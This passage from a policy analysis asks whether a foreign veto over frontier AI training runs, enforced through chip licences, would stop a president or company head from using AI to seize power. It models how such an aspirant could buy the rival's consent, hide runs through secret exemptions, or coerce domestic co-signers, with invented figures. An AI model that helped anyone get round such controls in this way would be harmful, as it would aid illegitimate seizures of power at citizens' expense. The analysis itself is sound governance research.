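A single ruler may also be easier to deal with than a president who shares power with a legislature. The Senate has to approve treaties, and in 1999 it rejected a ban on nuclear testing that Bill Clinton had signed. Congress can also make foreign policy that a president would not have chosen, as it did in 1979 when it strengthened American commitments to Taiwan after Jimmy Carter had recognised the government in Beijing. A ruler who could ignore Congress could offer concessions that no lawful president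 could deliver. He could also withdraw them at will, which would make it harder to win Beijing's agreement by offering them.

The rival is fairly likely to get these benefits if the president succeeds, but they are modest. The danger of a decisive advantage is much less certain but far larger. A leadership that took this danger seriously would probably refuse to sign, while one that dismissed world domination as science fiction might well agree.

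### Foreign danger and domestic illegitimacy

A rival's fear of a decisive US advantage is a flawed protection for Americans against a power grab, because a lawful government could gain the same advantage from the same training run. In Forethought's argument about coups, dominance comes from the country's lead in AI, and the coup determines only who controls it. In the later note on world government, an elected government's project could become just as dominant without a coup.

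Forethought considers control by a coalition of democracies far better than control by one person, because the coalition would represent hundreds of millions of people. Beijing has less reason to care about that difference, because neither an American dictator nor an elected American government would represent China's 1.4 billion people.

A rival may care little whether the other country's ruler took power legitimately, as Patell and Guest's analysis shows. They ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them, and they don't assume that anyone has seized power illegally. They suggest that an adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is on course to get it, or that America would use it that way. Only the last doubt depends much on who governs in Washington. Even then, the adversary cares about the ruler's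 intentions towards foreigners, and how he came to power is at most a clue to them.

The model in their appendix makes the point more precise. A threatened state can fight a preventive war, at a known cost, or wait and risk a much larger loss if the leading state turns out to be aggressive. The same reasoning extends to a veto if the cost of refusing a signature replaces the cost of war. Let *r* be the cost of refusing, *V* the loss if the applicant uses the new AI to destroy China's independence, and *p* the chance that he does so. Beijing refuses when

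*p* × *V* > *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / *V*

This condition does not depend on legality. Suppose *V* is 100 and *r* is 5, so that Beijing refuses whenever *p* exceeds 5%. These values and the chances below are invented.

| Applicant | Chance he uses the AI against China | Expected loss from signing | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful president seeking a stronger military model | 10% | 10 | Refuse |
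| Usurper with ambitions abroad | 30% | 30 | Refuse |
| Usurper who wants only to rule at home | 2% | 2 | Sign |

The lawful president in this example cannot get his model. His government loses whatever defensive or scientific benefits the model would have brought, and American citizens are no safer from dictatorship.

Beijing would accept a usurper who limits his ambitions to the United States. He might want an AI model for surveillance, policing and managing a purged civil service, and such a model would be of little use against a nuclear power. He might also promise to reduce American forces in Asia, which would further lower Beijing's estimate of its losses. He could be as bad for Americans as a usurper with ambitions abroad, or worse if staying out of foreign affairs leaves him more time for repression.

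China would probably refuse the president in the opening case, because a model that could take over the American military's autonomous weapons might also be able to attack China's. But it would give the same answer to a lawful president who asked for the model to test American defences.

### When the usurper is also the greater danger

A leader who breaks his own country's constitution may be more likely to attack other countries. If that were true of an American leader, Beijing would have reason to oppose him for its own safety, and opposing him would also protect American citizens, even if Beijing had no concern for them.

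Patell and Guest's proposals lend this reply some support. They suggest that America could reassure adversaries by appointing military and political leaders with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over the use of force, and letting more legislators see secret weapons programmes that involve AI. A president carrying out a self-coup would probably do the reverse: promote loyalists, sideline Congress and hide his best weapons from it. Beijing could observe much of this and raise its estimate of the danger.

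Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem. In models of signalling, a state's intentions are usually fixed, but in reality officials are replaced and people change their minds, especially as they gain power. Adversaries may therefore assume that a state close to dominance will become aggressive, whatever its leaders intend today. They would suspect this more readily if the state's president had just broken the law to expand his own power.

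However, the difference between him and a lawful president may be smaller than it looks. Congress already has only loose control over the use of American force. Patell and Guest describe how administrations justified air strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without congressional authorisation, and the Trump administration took a similar position on its 2025 strikes against Iran's nuclear programme. A president can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight senior members of Congress. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it.

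Type shift also applies to lawful governments. An election can replace a cautious president with a belligerent one a few months after Beijing signs an agreement. Beijing at least knows whom it is dealing with if America has a ruler for life, but it cannot hope for a milder successor in four years. That matters because, as Patell and Guest observe, an adversary might need America to hold back only until the adversary can catch up.

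An aggressive leader who is trying to seize power also has good reason to look harmless. In Patell and Guest's models, a rival cannot tell aggressive leaders from restrained ones by the sacrifices they make in advance. An aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so he is willing to make the same sacrifice and wait. The president could make a generous offer on Taiwan while he waits for his AI model, and Beijing would learn little from it about what he would do once he had it.

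With these complications, a veto distinguishes between lawful and unlawful rulers only in a particular range. Write *p*(lawful) and *p*(usurper) for Beijing's estimates of the danger from each. Beijing signs for the lawful president and refuses the usurper only if

*p*(lawful) < *r* / *V* < *p*(usurper)

With the 10% and 30% in the table and *V* at 100, Beijing treats the two men differently only if the cost of refusing, *r*, is between 10 and 30. If the cost is lower, it refuses both, and if it is higher, it signs for both. If *V* rises to 400 while *r* stays at 20, the threshold falls from 20% to 5%, and the lawful president loses his run too. So the more Beijing fears American dominance, the less anyone can infer from its refusals about how an American ruler came to power.

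A mutual veto over training runs might make Beijing more selective, because Washington could answer every refusal by blocking a Chinese run. Beijing might then save its objections for the applicants it feared most, such as a usurper with ambitions abroad. It would be even less likely to block a usurper who wanted only to rule at home.

### A company as the aspirant

Forethought argues in its note on world government that a private developer is the least likely kind of project to achieve world domination, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch the company and can take it over. A company head who wants to seize power has to overcome that government before he can threaten Beijing.

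Beijing may not see the company as separate from the state. After Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, surpassed human players, Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. AI companies and the American state do overlap in practice, and Patell and Guest cite military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million. An official who already regards these companies as part of the American state might see a corporate seizure of power as a change in who controls an existing threat.

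A company head who seized power would still be harder for Beijing to assess than a president, because he may have no foreign-policy record, advisers or history of dealings with Beijing. Forethought expects that AI built by a private company would by default answer either to its chief executive or to the company's governance, and it considers autocracy likely if the AI answers to the chief executive. Uncertainty about such a person could push Beijing towards refusal, although he might also seem appealing if his fortune depended on Chinese customers or suppliers.

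Beijing could also warn the American government, which has strong reasons to stop the plot. It lacks this option when the aspirant is the president. A warning demands less of Beijing than a veto and does not require blocking the company's lawful work. But Washington might suspect a trick meant to cripple a leading American company, and Beijing might prefer to say nothing and let the company and the government fight each other.

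Exposing the plot could even leave Beijing worse off. Forethought expects that if a private company came close to building human-level AI, its government would take over the project. A warning from Beijing might make that takeover happen sooner. The American constitution would survive, and China would face a state project with greater resources and closer ties to the military.

### Washington as the holder of the veto

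Weeks's findings give the United States a reason to protect collective rule in China. If dictatorships are no more warlike than democracies when a civilian elite can restrain the leader, the United States should prefer that the Party remain able to remove its general secretary. On this view, an American refusal that saved the Central Committee from a general secretary with loyal security robots would also make the United States safer.

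This argument depends on how much Washington believes the Party still restrains its leader. American officials who thought that Xi Jinping already ruled largely alone would see little extra danger if he removed the last formal checks. They would also have trouble noticing the change, because the Party's leaders settle their disputes in private, whereas Congress debates war powers in public.

Washington's incentives differ from Beijing's. As long as America leads in AI, a Chinese usurper is less likely to gain a decisive advantage from a single training run, which weakens Washington's best reason for stopping him in particular. But Washington would still have a reason to refuse Chinese frontier runs in general, because each might narrow the American lead. It could therefore block a run approved by the whole Politburo as readily as one meant to overthrow the Politburo.

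Turmoil in China might tempt Washington more than it should. Some Americans would hope that a failed power grab would discredit the Party and lead to a freer China, and the peaceful end of the Cold War encourages that hope. These Americans could see a refusal as a favour to the Party. But the attempt could instead succeed and put China's nuclear weapons under the control of one man whom nobody can remove.

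A power grab aimed only at Chinese citizens would give Washington much less reason to act. American officials might see a leader who used AI to break the Central Committee's power, but kept trade open and left Taiwan alone, as a more predictable partner than a divided Politburo. Washington would then sign an agreement with him, as Beijing would with an American leader who met the same test.

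## Whether the aspirant could buy the rival's consent

A rival that would rather see the aspirant fail might still consent if he offered it enough. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use a veto mainly to win concessions, so an American president could reasonably ask Beijing what it wants in return.

### Why a veto has a price

Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that if the American government made radio frequencies private property, trade would move them to whoever valued them most (Medema 2020, *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*). *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) generalised the argument with the example of a farmer whose neighbour's cattle destroy part of his crop. The farmer clears $2 from a piece of land, and the cattle-raiser has to pay him $3 for the damage. The farmer would leave the land idle for anything above $2, and the cattle-raiser would pay anything below $3 to stop him planting.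 Both gain at any price in between, and the exact price depends on how shrewdly they bargain.

In the version that Medema defends, the Coase theorem holds that when people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, resources go to efficient uses whoever holds the rights at first. For example, if the law did not make a cattle-raiser pay a farmer for damage, the farmer would pay him to keep fewer animals, and the herd would end up the same size as if the cattle-raiser had to pay. The law would affect who pays whom but not how they use the land, which they would settle by bargaining. Economists still dispute many looser versions of the theorem, and Medema describes costless bargaining as a fiction that Coase found convenient for attacking other theories.

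The holder of a veto over training runs can also trade that right. If Beijing could sell its consent freely, the president would get his run whenever he valued it more than Beijing valued stopping it, though he would have to pay Beijing.

Suppose, for example, that the run makes success certain, and that seizing power is worth 100 to the president and would leave Beijing 30 worse off. Any payment to Beijing between 30 and 100 then leaves both better off than if Beijing refused. They have a surplus of 70 to share, and an even split means a payment of 65, which leaves each of them 35 ahead.

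The calculation leaves out the 500 that the American public would lose. If every citizen could join the bargaining without any difficulty, the public would offer Beijing far more to refuse than the president could offer it to sign. The scheme destroys 430 more than it creates (100 − 30 − 500), so by Coase's reasoning it would not go ahead. But hundreds of millions of people cannot assemble a secret counter-offer to a foreign government, and most would not know that they needed one. Holcombe, who applies the Coase theorem to politics, describes the elite as the people who can easily bargain over policy, often in ways that harm everyone else. A president and a foreign leader with a private line between them fit that description.

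Tradable rights also tempt their holders to create problems so that they can be paid to stop. Coase concedes that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment for shrinking it. Beijing could likewise object to harmless runs to get more in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry that when shared rules expire, a state could similarly demand "excessive concessions" for its signature. Some of Beijing's refusals would therefore be attempts to get a better offer, and citizens could not rely on them to last.

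### Haggling when neither side knows the other's limit

The president may not know that Beijing would lose 30 from a seizure. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that it would lose 30 and a 30% chance that it would lose 80. If he makes a single offer of just over 30, he has a 70% chance of gaining about 70, which averages to about 49. If he offers just over 80, Beijing will certainly accept, but he gains only about 20. He does better with the low offer, despite the 30% risk that Beijing rejects it.

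*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses this reasoning to explain why states sometimes fight when a deal would have suited both. The president can't solve the problem by asking Beijing for its true cost, because Beijing would claim 80 either way. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russian diplomats warned that their country would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders largely ignored them, partly because they expected Russia to exaggerate. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

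In practice, the president could improve his offer after a refusal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes how a state unsure of its opponent's limits can keep improving its offer until the opponent settles. Repeated offers would make a sale more likely but slower, and a president whose term ends in January may not have time for many rounds.

### Promises to pay after the seizure

A president who offers to pay only once he is in control will find it harder to buy Beijing's consent, because by then he will have the model and no longer need the signature. Suppose he promises everything that success is worth to him, 100, and keeps his word with probability *q*. Beijing expects to receive 100 × *q* and lose 30, so it should sign only if *q* is at least 0.3. If he promises the price of 65 instead, *q* must be at least 30/65, or about 0.46.

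Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, one state's military power is about to grow. It would like to promise its neighbour generous terms permanently, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Even conceding everything in dispute today may not make up for the worse terms the neighbour would get in every later year. If it doesn't, the neighbour attacks while it still can. Fearon stresses that the neighbour need not fear being attacked to do this, because it can be moved solely by the worse peace it would later have to accept. Beijing could refuse the aspirant's offer for the same reason, even if it expected the new American ruler never to attack China.

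Powell gives a more general condition for when such bargains fail. Let *B* be the total value that the two sides have to divide, now and later. Let *M*(rival) be what the rival can secure now without a deal, and *M*(aspirant) what the aspirant could secure by himself in the next period, after his power has grown. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two sides care about the future. Rearranged, Powell's condition says that bargaining breaks down if

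*M*(rival) + *δ* × *M*(aspirant) > *B*

Suppose *B* is 200, *M*(rival) is 90 and *δ* is close to 1. If the run would let the president secure 100 on his own, the left side is 190, which is less than *B*, and a bargain can hold. If it would let him secure 150, the left side is 240, which is more than *B*. He could not then credibly promise to leave Beijing as much as it can get by refusing, even though both would prefer a binding deal. Large, sudden gains in power, such as a successful coup, are therefore the hardest to bargain over.

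The president could reduce the problem by delivering some of his concessions up front. If Beijing thinks there is only a one in ten chance that he will keep his promises, a promise of concessions worth 100 is worth 10 to it, well short of the 30 it requires. But if he delivers 23 now and promises the other 77, Beijing can expect about 31. Delivering the full 30 in advance would remove the problem.

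It also lets Beijing cheat him by taking the payment and then refusing to sign. The two sides could reduce this risk by exchanging the payment and signature at the same moment. One licence for the whole run would suit the president better than a series of short ones, since with short licences Beijing could collect a concession each month and withhold the last signature.

Long-term control over the chips would help Beijing enforce a new ruler's promise. Under the broad veto, though not the narrow one, the data centres running his robot soldiers might be left without valid licences if he broke his word. He would depend on Beijing until he could replace or unlock the chips, and he would have a strong reason to try.

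*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which commitment problems undermined efficient agreements, and giving players more ways to commit themselves led to better results for the group. Better ways to commit would be bad for citizens whose president is buying a rival's consent, since the deal would harm them and they would have no say in it.

Beijing would reject some seizures of power whatever the president could offer. If a successful seizure would be a loss of 150 for China and a gain of only 100 for him, no deal could benefit both sides, even if he compensated China in advance and everyone trusted him. A Chinese leadership that feared a decisive American advantage would consider its loss at least that large.

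### What he could hand over first

A president can make some concessions within days and without Congress. If he makes them in advance to win the rival's consent, their value to the rival depends on how easily he could reverse them.

| Payment | Before the signature? | Could he take it back later? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's signature on a Chinese frontier run | Yes, in a direct swap | No, once the run is finished |
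| Chipmaking machines or advanced chips now under export controls | Yes, if he can arrange delivery in time | He could stop spare parts and further sales |
| Copies of existing American models | Yes | No |
| Intelligence about American forces in Asia | Yes | No, but it goes out of date |
| Withdrawal of some ships and troops | Partly | Yes, within weeks or months |
| A promise to stay out of a war over Taiwan | No, because only a war would test it | Yes |
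| A promise never to use the new model against China | No | Yes |

The most convenient thing for the aspirant to offer may be its own signature in return. Each government would need the other's approval for its own runs, and officials would probably come to treat trading approvals as ordinary diplomacy. A president could then get approval for a coup through a trade that looked like all the others. Two leaders who were both planning coups could even approve each other's.

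Given its apparent preference for domestic suppliers, Beijing might value machines for making its own chips more than American chips.

A copy of the new model could be worth more than anything in the table, although it would not exist until the run had finished. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that will not run a new model until other states have received it. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the copy, but that a state with a copy could run it privately and the sender could not withdraw it. A guaranteed copy would also reduce the potential harm to China if the president succeeded. If it cut Beijing's expected loss from 150 to 50, a sale would become possible again. Some danger would remain, because Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with more chips could still use the same model much more widely. But a president whose enemies are all in Washington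 may give up little by sharing the model.

### Who bears the cost of the payment

In the worked example, the president gives up something he values at 65. Most of the concessions in the table would harm the country much more than they would harm him. Selectorate theory explains why some rulers find such concessions easy to make.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a large winning coalition has too many supporters to reward each one privately, and so has to offer policies that benefit people generally. A leader with a small coalition can give its members money, contracts and posts.

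*A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) applies this to governments that change their foreign policy in return for aid. A concession usually hurts the leader's supporters along with everyone else, so the leader has to compensate those supporters, which is easier when there are few of them. In the paper's model, the deal benefits the leaders of both countries and harms the citizens of the country that makes the concession. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2007) finds that the leaders most likely to give aid depend on large coalitions and expect valuable concessions in return. For example, the United States cancelled Egypt's military debts of about $7 billion after Egypt, an autocracy, joined the coalition against Iraq in 1990.

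Suppose that abandoning an ally costs each American the equivalent of $1,000. A president who needs 70 million voters would have to give them $70 billion in other benefits to make up for it. A ruler who needs only 5,000 officers and officials could compensate them all for $5 million. If AI systems did the work of most of those officers, he would need even fewer supporters, and compensating them for giving up the country's interests would take almost no money.

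This means a usurper's promises carry little political risk for him mainly after he has won, when Beijing has the least reason to believe them. Before the seizure, he still needs a larger group of supporters, some of whom would object to an obvious concession to China. A president in his last term is a partial exception because he no longer needs the voters.

The theory also applies to the leader selling his consent. The loss of 30 in the example falls on China as a whole. If the Chinese leader's own supporters bore only 5 of it and received most of the payment, he might accept much less than 30. An American president asked to approve a power grab in China would have to satisfy more people, but could do so with a trade agreement that voters liked.

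Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that their aid model is supported by data on the aid that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave between 1960 and 2001. This is some evidence that small coalitions make foreign-policy concessions easier to buy. But aid donors are usually much richer than recipients, and the concessions they buy are much smaller than consent to a coup in a superpower.

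Critics object that a country's constitution gives only a rough idea of how many supporters its leader needs. Coalition size also tends to rise and fall with democracy, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of supporters from that of other features of democratic government. The theory assumes that leaders care mainly about staying in office. A nationalist usurper might refuse on principle to give up anything to China, or might refuse because his few supporters were nationalists themselves.

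### Rival bids from the lawful government

When the aspirant heads a company, the lawful government can bid against him for Beijing's consent. Suppose again that success is worth 100 to him and would leave Beijing worse off by 30. If he offers Beijing the full 100, its net gain is 70. If the American government values its own survival at 300, another invented figure, it can offer Beijing 80 to refuse and still have a net gain of 220. It can also offer things he does not control, such as export licences and troop movements. His main advantage is speed, because he could send copies of his models to Beijing the same night.

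The US government can bid against the aspirant only if it knows about the plot. Beijing has a reason to tell it, since a second bidder usually raises the price. However, once Washington has the name of the company, it can send in the FBI and no longer needs Beijing to refuse the aspirant. Beijing would want payment before it gave the details, and Washington would be reluctant to pay for an accusation it could not check. They might agree that Beijing would first provide partial evidence, or that Washington would pay a reward if the accusation proved true.

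In a self-coup, nobody has the authority to make the competing bid. The president commands the diplomats and controls export licences. Congress could pass a law rewarding Beijing for a refusal, but he could veto it, and the debate would take place in public. The leader of the opposition could promise concessions after the next election, but Beijing might doubt that the election would be held. The Logan Act of 1799 also makes it a crime for unauthorized Americans to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. Prosecutors have almost never used it, but a president could cite it to call his opponents traitors, and many voters might agree.

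The same difference exists in China. If the Party leadership learned that a company chief was plotting a power grab and seeking Washington's consent, it could offer Washington more than he had. A member of the Central Committee who asked the Americans to block the general secretary's power grab would risk his life.

Beijing or Washington could refuse even without a competing offer. But the public's loss of 500 affects the outcome only if someone can act on it, and in a self-coup the official who would normally do so is the one seizing power.

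### Approving one faction and blocking another

Aarne and Petrie describe licences that apply to particular devices, and warn that an authority could use them to restrict particular users. If Beijing could issue such licences for American chips, it could approve runs by a company whose head it liked and refuse those of his competitors.

Competition between factions would let Beijing demand larger concessions. Suppose each of two factions gains 100 if it alone gets a new model and loses 100 if the other gets it. Each would then offer concessions worth up to 200 to have its own training run approved and the other's blocked, twice what a single applicant would offer for a gain of 100. Beijing might prefer the weaker faction, which would need its help for longer. Germany similarly helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917. Beijing could also switch sides whenever one faction pulled ahead.

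If the aspirant can buy the rival's consent, the veto could leave citizens worse off than having no veto. For example, the president might want a model for taking over weapons, while a defence agency loyal to the constitution wants one for protecting them. If Beijing approves only the president's model, the veto denies the agency a model it might have used to stop him.

Selective approval by Beijing would have a limited effect because American officials would decide which applications it received. A president in full control of the licensing office could withhold the defence agency's application and would not need Beijing to block it. Selective approval is most dangerous when companies apply separately or when two groups of officials both claim to speak for the government.

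Favouritism would be harder if the chips could not be used to single out particular users. Aarne and Petrie mention a lock that lets chips work only near an approved server, which restricts where they run without distinguishing between individual devices. Such a lock would do little to prevent favouritism if the two factions used different data centres.

### What a sale would still cost the aspirant

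Beijing's veto could deter some power grabs even if Beijing is willing to sell its consent. Take a riskier version of the example, in which the president has a 0.6 probability of success, gains 100 if he succeeds and loses 100 if he fails. Before any payment, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 to him, so he would pay at most 20 in advance. Beijing loses 30 if he succeeds. If it would also lose 10 from the turmoil of a failed attempt, its expected loss is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22. It would want at least that much, so they could not agree on a price.

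This protection disappears if the president can buy Beijing's consent with something whose loss would fall mostly on other people. Intelligence about an ally's defences might be worth 22 to Beijing, while the president would personally lose only 3 by handing it over. Having to buy consent is a better deterrent for a company chief, who would have to give up his own technology or money, at least until he controlled the state.

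Delay could do more to protect citizens. While the president bargains, an election may come closer, an official may resign and talk, or the generals may make their own plans. But the delay ends once Beijing asks for something he can give, and a leadership that wanted the money or the model would have no reason to prolong the bargaining.

Bargaining would also reveal something about his plan. He told Beijing that the run was a routine upgrade, so an offer as large as withdrawing a fleet would make Chinese officials suspicious even if they had missed every other sign. They could then demand more, expose him, or keep the record of his offer and blackmail him for years. American intelligence officers might also learn of the deal by intercepting Chinese messages about it, though their agencies report to him. A swap of signatures would reveal much less, since both governments would be making such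 swaps all the time.

### Making consent harder to sell

Governments could publish every request for a frontier run, with its size, its location and the name of the official who applied. Congress and the press could then ask what a large unexplained run was for. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature, so that no state could secretly sign two conflicting sets of rules. The numbering could also show that a licence was missing from the public record. But publication would not reveal a run's purpose or what the president had given the rival in return for its consent. The armed forces would also demand exemptions for secret work, and a president planning a self-coup would probably use one to hide the run.

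A domestic co-signer would change the bargain more. The chips could also require a signature from a court or a bipartisan congressional committee. If the co-signer gave full weight to the public's loss of 500, a president who valued success at 100 could not offer enough to win its consent. The people holding the key might still be open to bribery or threats, and winning over individuals could take far less than 500. Aarne and Petrie consider dividing one state's votes among independent representatives, but they expect governments to pressure those representatives into voting as a bloc. A president could likewise try to coerce the co-signer by dismissing or arresting its members.

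A foreign keyholder could make that harder. If the chips enforced a rule requiring a domestic co-signer, and every major state had to approve any change to it, the president could not legally or technically remove the rule by decree. He would have to seize the co-signer's key or buy the other states' agreement to abolish the rule. The foreign veto would then protect a domestic safeguard instead of depending on Beijing's opinion of each run. China has no obvious body to hold such a key. The Central Committee might be a suitable holder if the plot were against the Party's own procedures, but only while its members could defy the general secretary.

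Adding foreign keyholders who must all sign would also raise the price. If three keyholders would each lose 30 from the president's success, he would have to pay at least 90 to buy their consent. A fourth would bring the total to 120, more than success is worth to him. But each keyholder could also block lawful runs or demand payment for approving them. Aarne and Petrie warn that larger groups would take longer to agree on changes to the rules, and the same would probably be true of licences.

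If any two of three foreign signatures were enough, the president could approach whichever states asked for least. The three might undercut one another until each asked for close to 30, or about 60 for two signatures. Extra keyholders are also less useful when a single concession would satisfy several of them. China and Russia might both sign if the United States withdrew from its alliances, a concession the president would have to make only once. Democratic allies that depended on those alliances would lose from the withdrawal, so he would need to offer them something else.

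## What statistical and survey studies find about foreign reactions to coups

Political scientists have counted governments' responses to seizures of power abroad and to foreign elections that seemed likely to go against them. Nobody in these cases held a veto over computing, but the counts help show whether outside powers respond to a seizure's illegality or to its effect on their own interests.

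### Who reacts to a coup

Most of this research covers ordinary coups, in which somebody else removes the leader. A widely used dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) lists attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to oust the country's leader. This definition excludes a president who illegally stays in office and a company chief who attacks the state from outside. Studies that use such lists therefore apply only by analogy to the power grabs considered here.

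Shannon, Thyne and colleagues (2015), in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, asked whether outsiders react to coups on principle, such as to protect democracy, or for material reasons, such as to protect oil exports. They counted the signals that states and international organisations sent after coups between 1950 and 2011. Coups against democracies and in wealthy countries drew more signals. States reacted when a coup threatened a democracy, while international organisations reacted to coups in Africa and to those after the Cold War. The researchers were surprised that coups in countries that produced oil or traded heavily did not necessarily draw more signals, and they concluded that principle seemed to matter more than material interest.

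This result is the strongest statistical evidence that foreign governments care about legality. It suggests that an American self-coup would provoke a large reaction, because it would threaten a democracy in a very rich country. But signals can be friendly or hostile, so a large number of them does not mean that most governments opposed the coup.

Many signals, such as foreign ministry statements, also require little sacrifice, so even a mild preference for democracy is enough to produce them. Refusing a licence, however, could lose Beijing a valuable concession or lead Washington to refuse a Chinese run in return. Governments are often less principled when acting on principle would hurt their interests. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (Thyne and Hitch, 2020) reports that most Western states quickly condemned the 2013 coup in Egypt, but American aid continued because President Obama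 avoided the word "coup", which would have legally required him to restrict that aid. The count also combines many governments, and a principle that leads democracies to protest may not influence Beijing.

### What foreign reactions change

Foreign support seems to help coup leaders stay in power. In *What Can Research on Coups Tell Us About Egypt?*, Thyne (2013) compared 205 leaders who took power by coup between 1951 and 2004 by the foreign reactions they received in their first six months. Those whom other states supported lasted on average over three years longer than those who faced a hostile response. For the reactions of the international community as a whole, the difference was over two years.

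Part of that difference may exist because foreign governments prefer to back winners. Imagine that half of all coup leaders are secure and last eight years on average, while the other half are fragile and last three. If outsiders support 80% of the secure leaders and 20% of the fragile ones, the supported leaders will average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 years and the others 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 years. The gap is three years even though foreign support did nothing. (These figures are invented.)

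A fuller study, *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018), takes some account of this problem. It combines data on foreign and domestic reactions with new data on how long coup leaders lasted, and considers whether the outside power had been on good terms with the country before the coup. It still finds that international responses strongly influenced how long leaders survived, especially responses from strong states and organisations. It also finds tentative evidence that states mattered most during the Cold War and international organisations afterwards. China and the United States are both strong states, so this is mildly encouraging for a veto. But the study measures how long leaders survive after a coup has succeeded, and a veto would have to work before then.

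Hostility from abroad can also make a surviving leader more repressive. Thyne and Hitch argue that support from democracies gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections, while condemnation pushes them towards authoritarian rule to survive. Their results indicate that foreign actors play a key part in how democratic the new regime becomes. If Beijing refused the president a licence and he seized power anyway with the tools he already had, the refusal could similarly leave him more isolated and more willing to use force at home. The comparison is loose, because Beijing could hardly offer him a democracy's approval in exchange for elections.

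Foreign pressure can influence who attempts a coup in the first place. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) summarises research by Goemans and Nikolay Marinov on elections after coups. When the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries lost a major source of aid almost immediately. The European Union, and later the United States, began to insist that coup leaders hold elections soon or lose their aid, and leaders who depended on that aid had no other donor to turn to. Goemans and Marinov found that elections followed coups significantly sooner after the Soviet collapse than before it, and that donors did withhold aid from leaders who failed to hold them.

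A plotter who expects to have to hold an election may decide that a coup isn't worth it. Place policies on a line, with the voter in the middle of the electorate at 0 and the current ruler at 10. An election should produce a policy close to 0. A plotter whose preferred policy is *x*, somewhere between the two, ends up *x* away from what he wants if he succeeds and 10 − *x* away if he does nothing. Leaving aside the danger to himself, he gains only if

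*x* < 10 − *x*, or *x* < 5

A plotter at 3 would go ahead, but one at 7 would not. Goemans and Marinov found fewer coups after 1992, as one would expect from this reasoning, but much else in world politics changed at the same time.

An outside power that could force an election would deter a president at the end of his last term even more effectively, because he would take the risks of a coup and still face the vote he wanted to avoid. But this would work only if his country depended on that power as heavily as a poor country depends on its donors, and the United States does not rely on Chinese aid. A veto would create some dependence, though only for new frontier models, and Beijing has shown little interest in promoting elections.

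While two blocs competed for clients, a coup leader who lost one donor could turn to the other. A president could do the same if a licence needed only one of two foreign signatures.

Consistent rules may deter coups even where outsiders have little power to punish those who stage them. The African Union suspends member states after coups. *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) found a meaningful decline in African coups, and found that the Union had a more pronounced effect than the end of the Cold War. The Union also influenced countries over which it had no obvious leverage.

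Later coups have undercut that optimism. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, recalls that in 2015 and 2017 observers celebrated the decline in coups, during Africa's longest period without one since decolonisation. Since 2020 soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries. The rule deterred plotters for a decade but not permanently. It was at least explicit, whereas no proposal commits China to refuse licences to American usurpers.

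Coup leaders may also try to earn acceptance abroad. Flinchum (2022), in *STAYING COMPLIANT OR STAYING IN OFFICE?*, found that governments born of coups tend to send more soldiers to peacekeeping missions, and that coup governments condemned by other countries sent more than those that were not. This fits the idea that a usurper can win consent by making concessions. But peacekeeping missions also keep potentially disloyal soldiers busy and paid, so the leaders may have been protecting themselves from another coup.

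### Self-coups in the data

Researchers have only recently begun to count self-coups systematically, and they disagree about which cases qualify. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) verifies 147 between 1950 and 2022, using original research and eight international datasets that differed significantly. It counts rapid, illegal power grabs by national leaders who want to weaken the institutions that check them, and excludes gradual takeovers. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* gives a similar total of 148 attempts from 1946 to early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Including gradual takeovers raises the total to several hundred.

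Scholars with decades of hindsight disagree about which events were self-coups, so a foreign ministry with a few weeks to decide on a licence will often be unsure too. Scholars' lists of self-coups would all include a president who dissolves Congress in a single night, but they might all leave out one who puts loyal AI systems into the agencies over three years with the courts' permission.

Leaders who carry out self-coups also tend to stay in power significantly longer than leaders who arrive by coup, according to Zhu's thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, for which Zhu compiled a dataset of self-coups from 1945 to 2024. This may simply be because a leader already in office has allies throughout the state and knows which officers to fear. For a rival, though, it means that an American president whose self-coup succeeded might stay in power for a long time.

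Zhu's results on ordinary coups support the idea that a veto could deter a power grab. He jointly estimated the chance that a coup is attempted and the chance that it succeeds, and found that plotters are more likely to act when success looks likely. Roughly half of all ordinary coup attempts since the Second World War have failed. Self-coups probably fail less often, and Zhu singles out post-communist countries for their high success rate. Deterring a leader who is likely to succeed requires a stronger deterrent.

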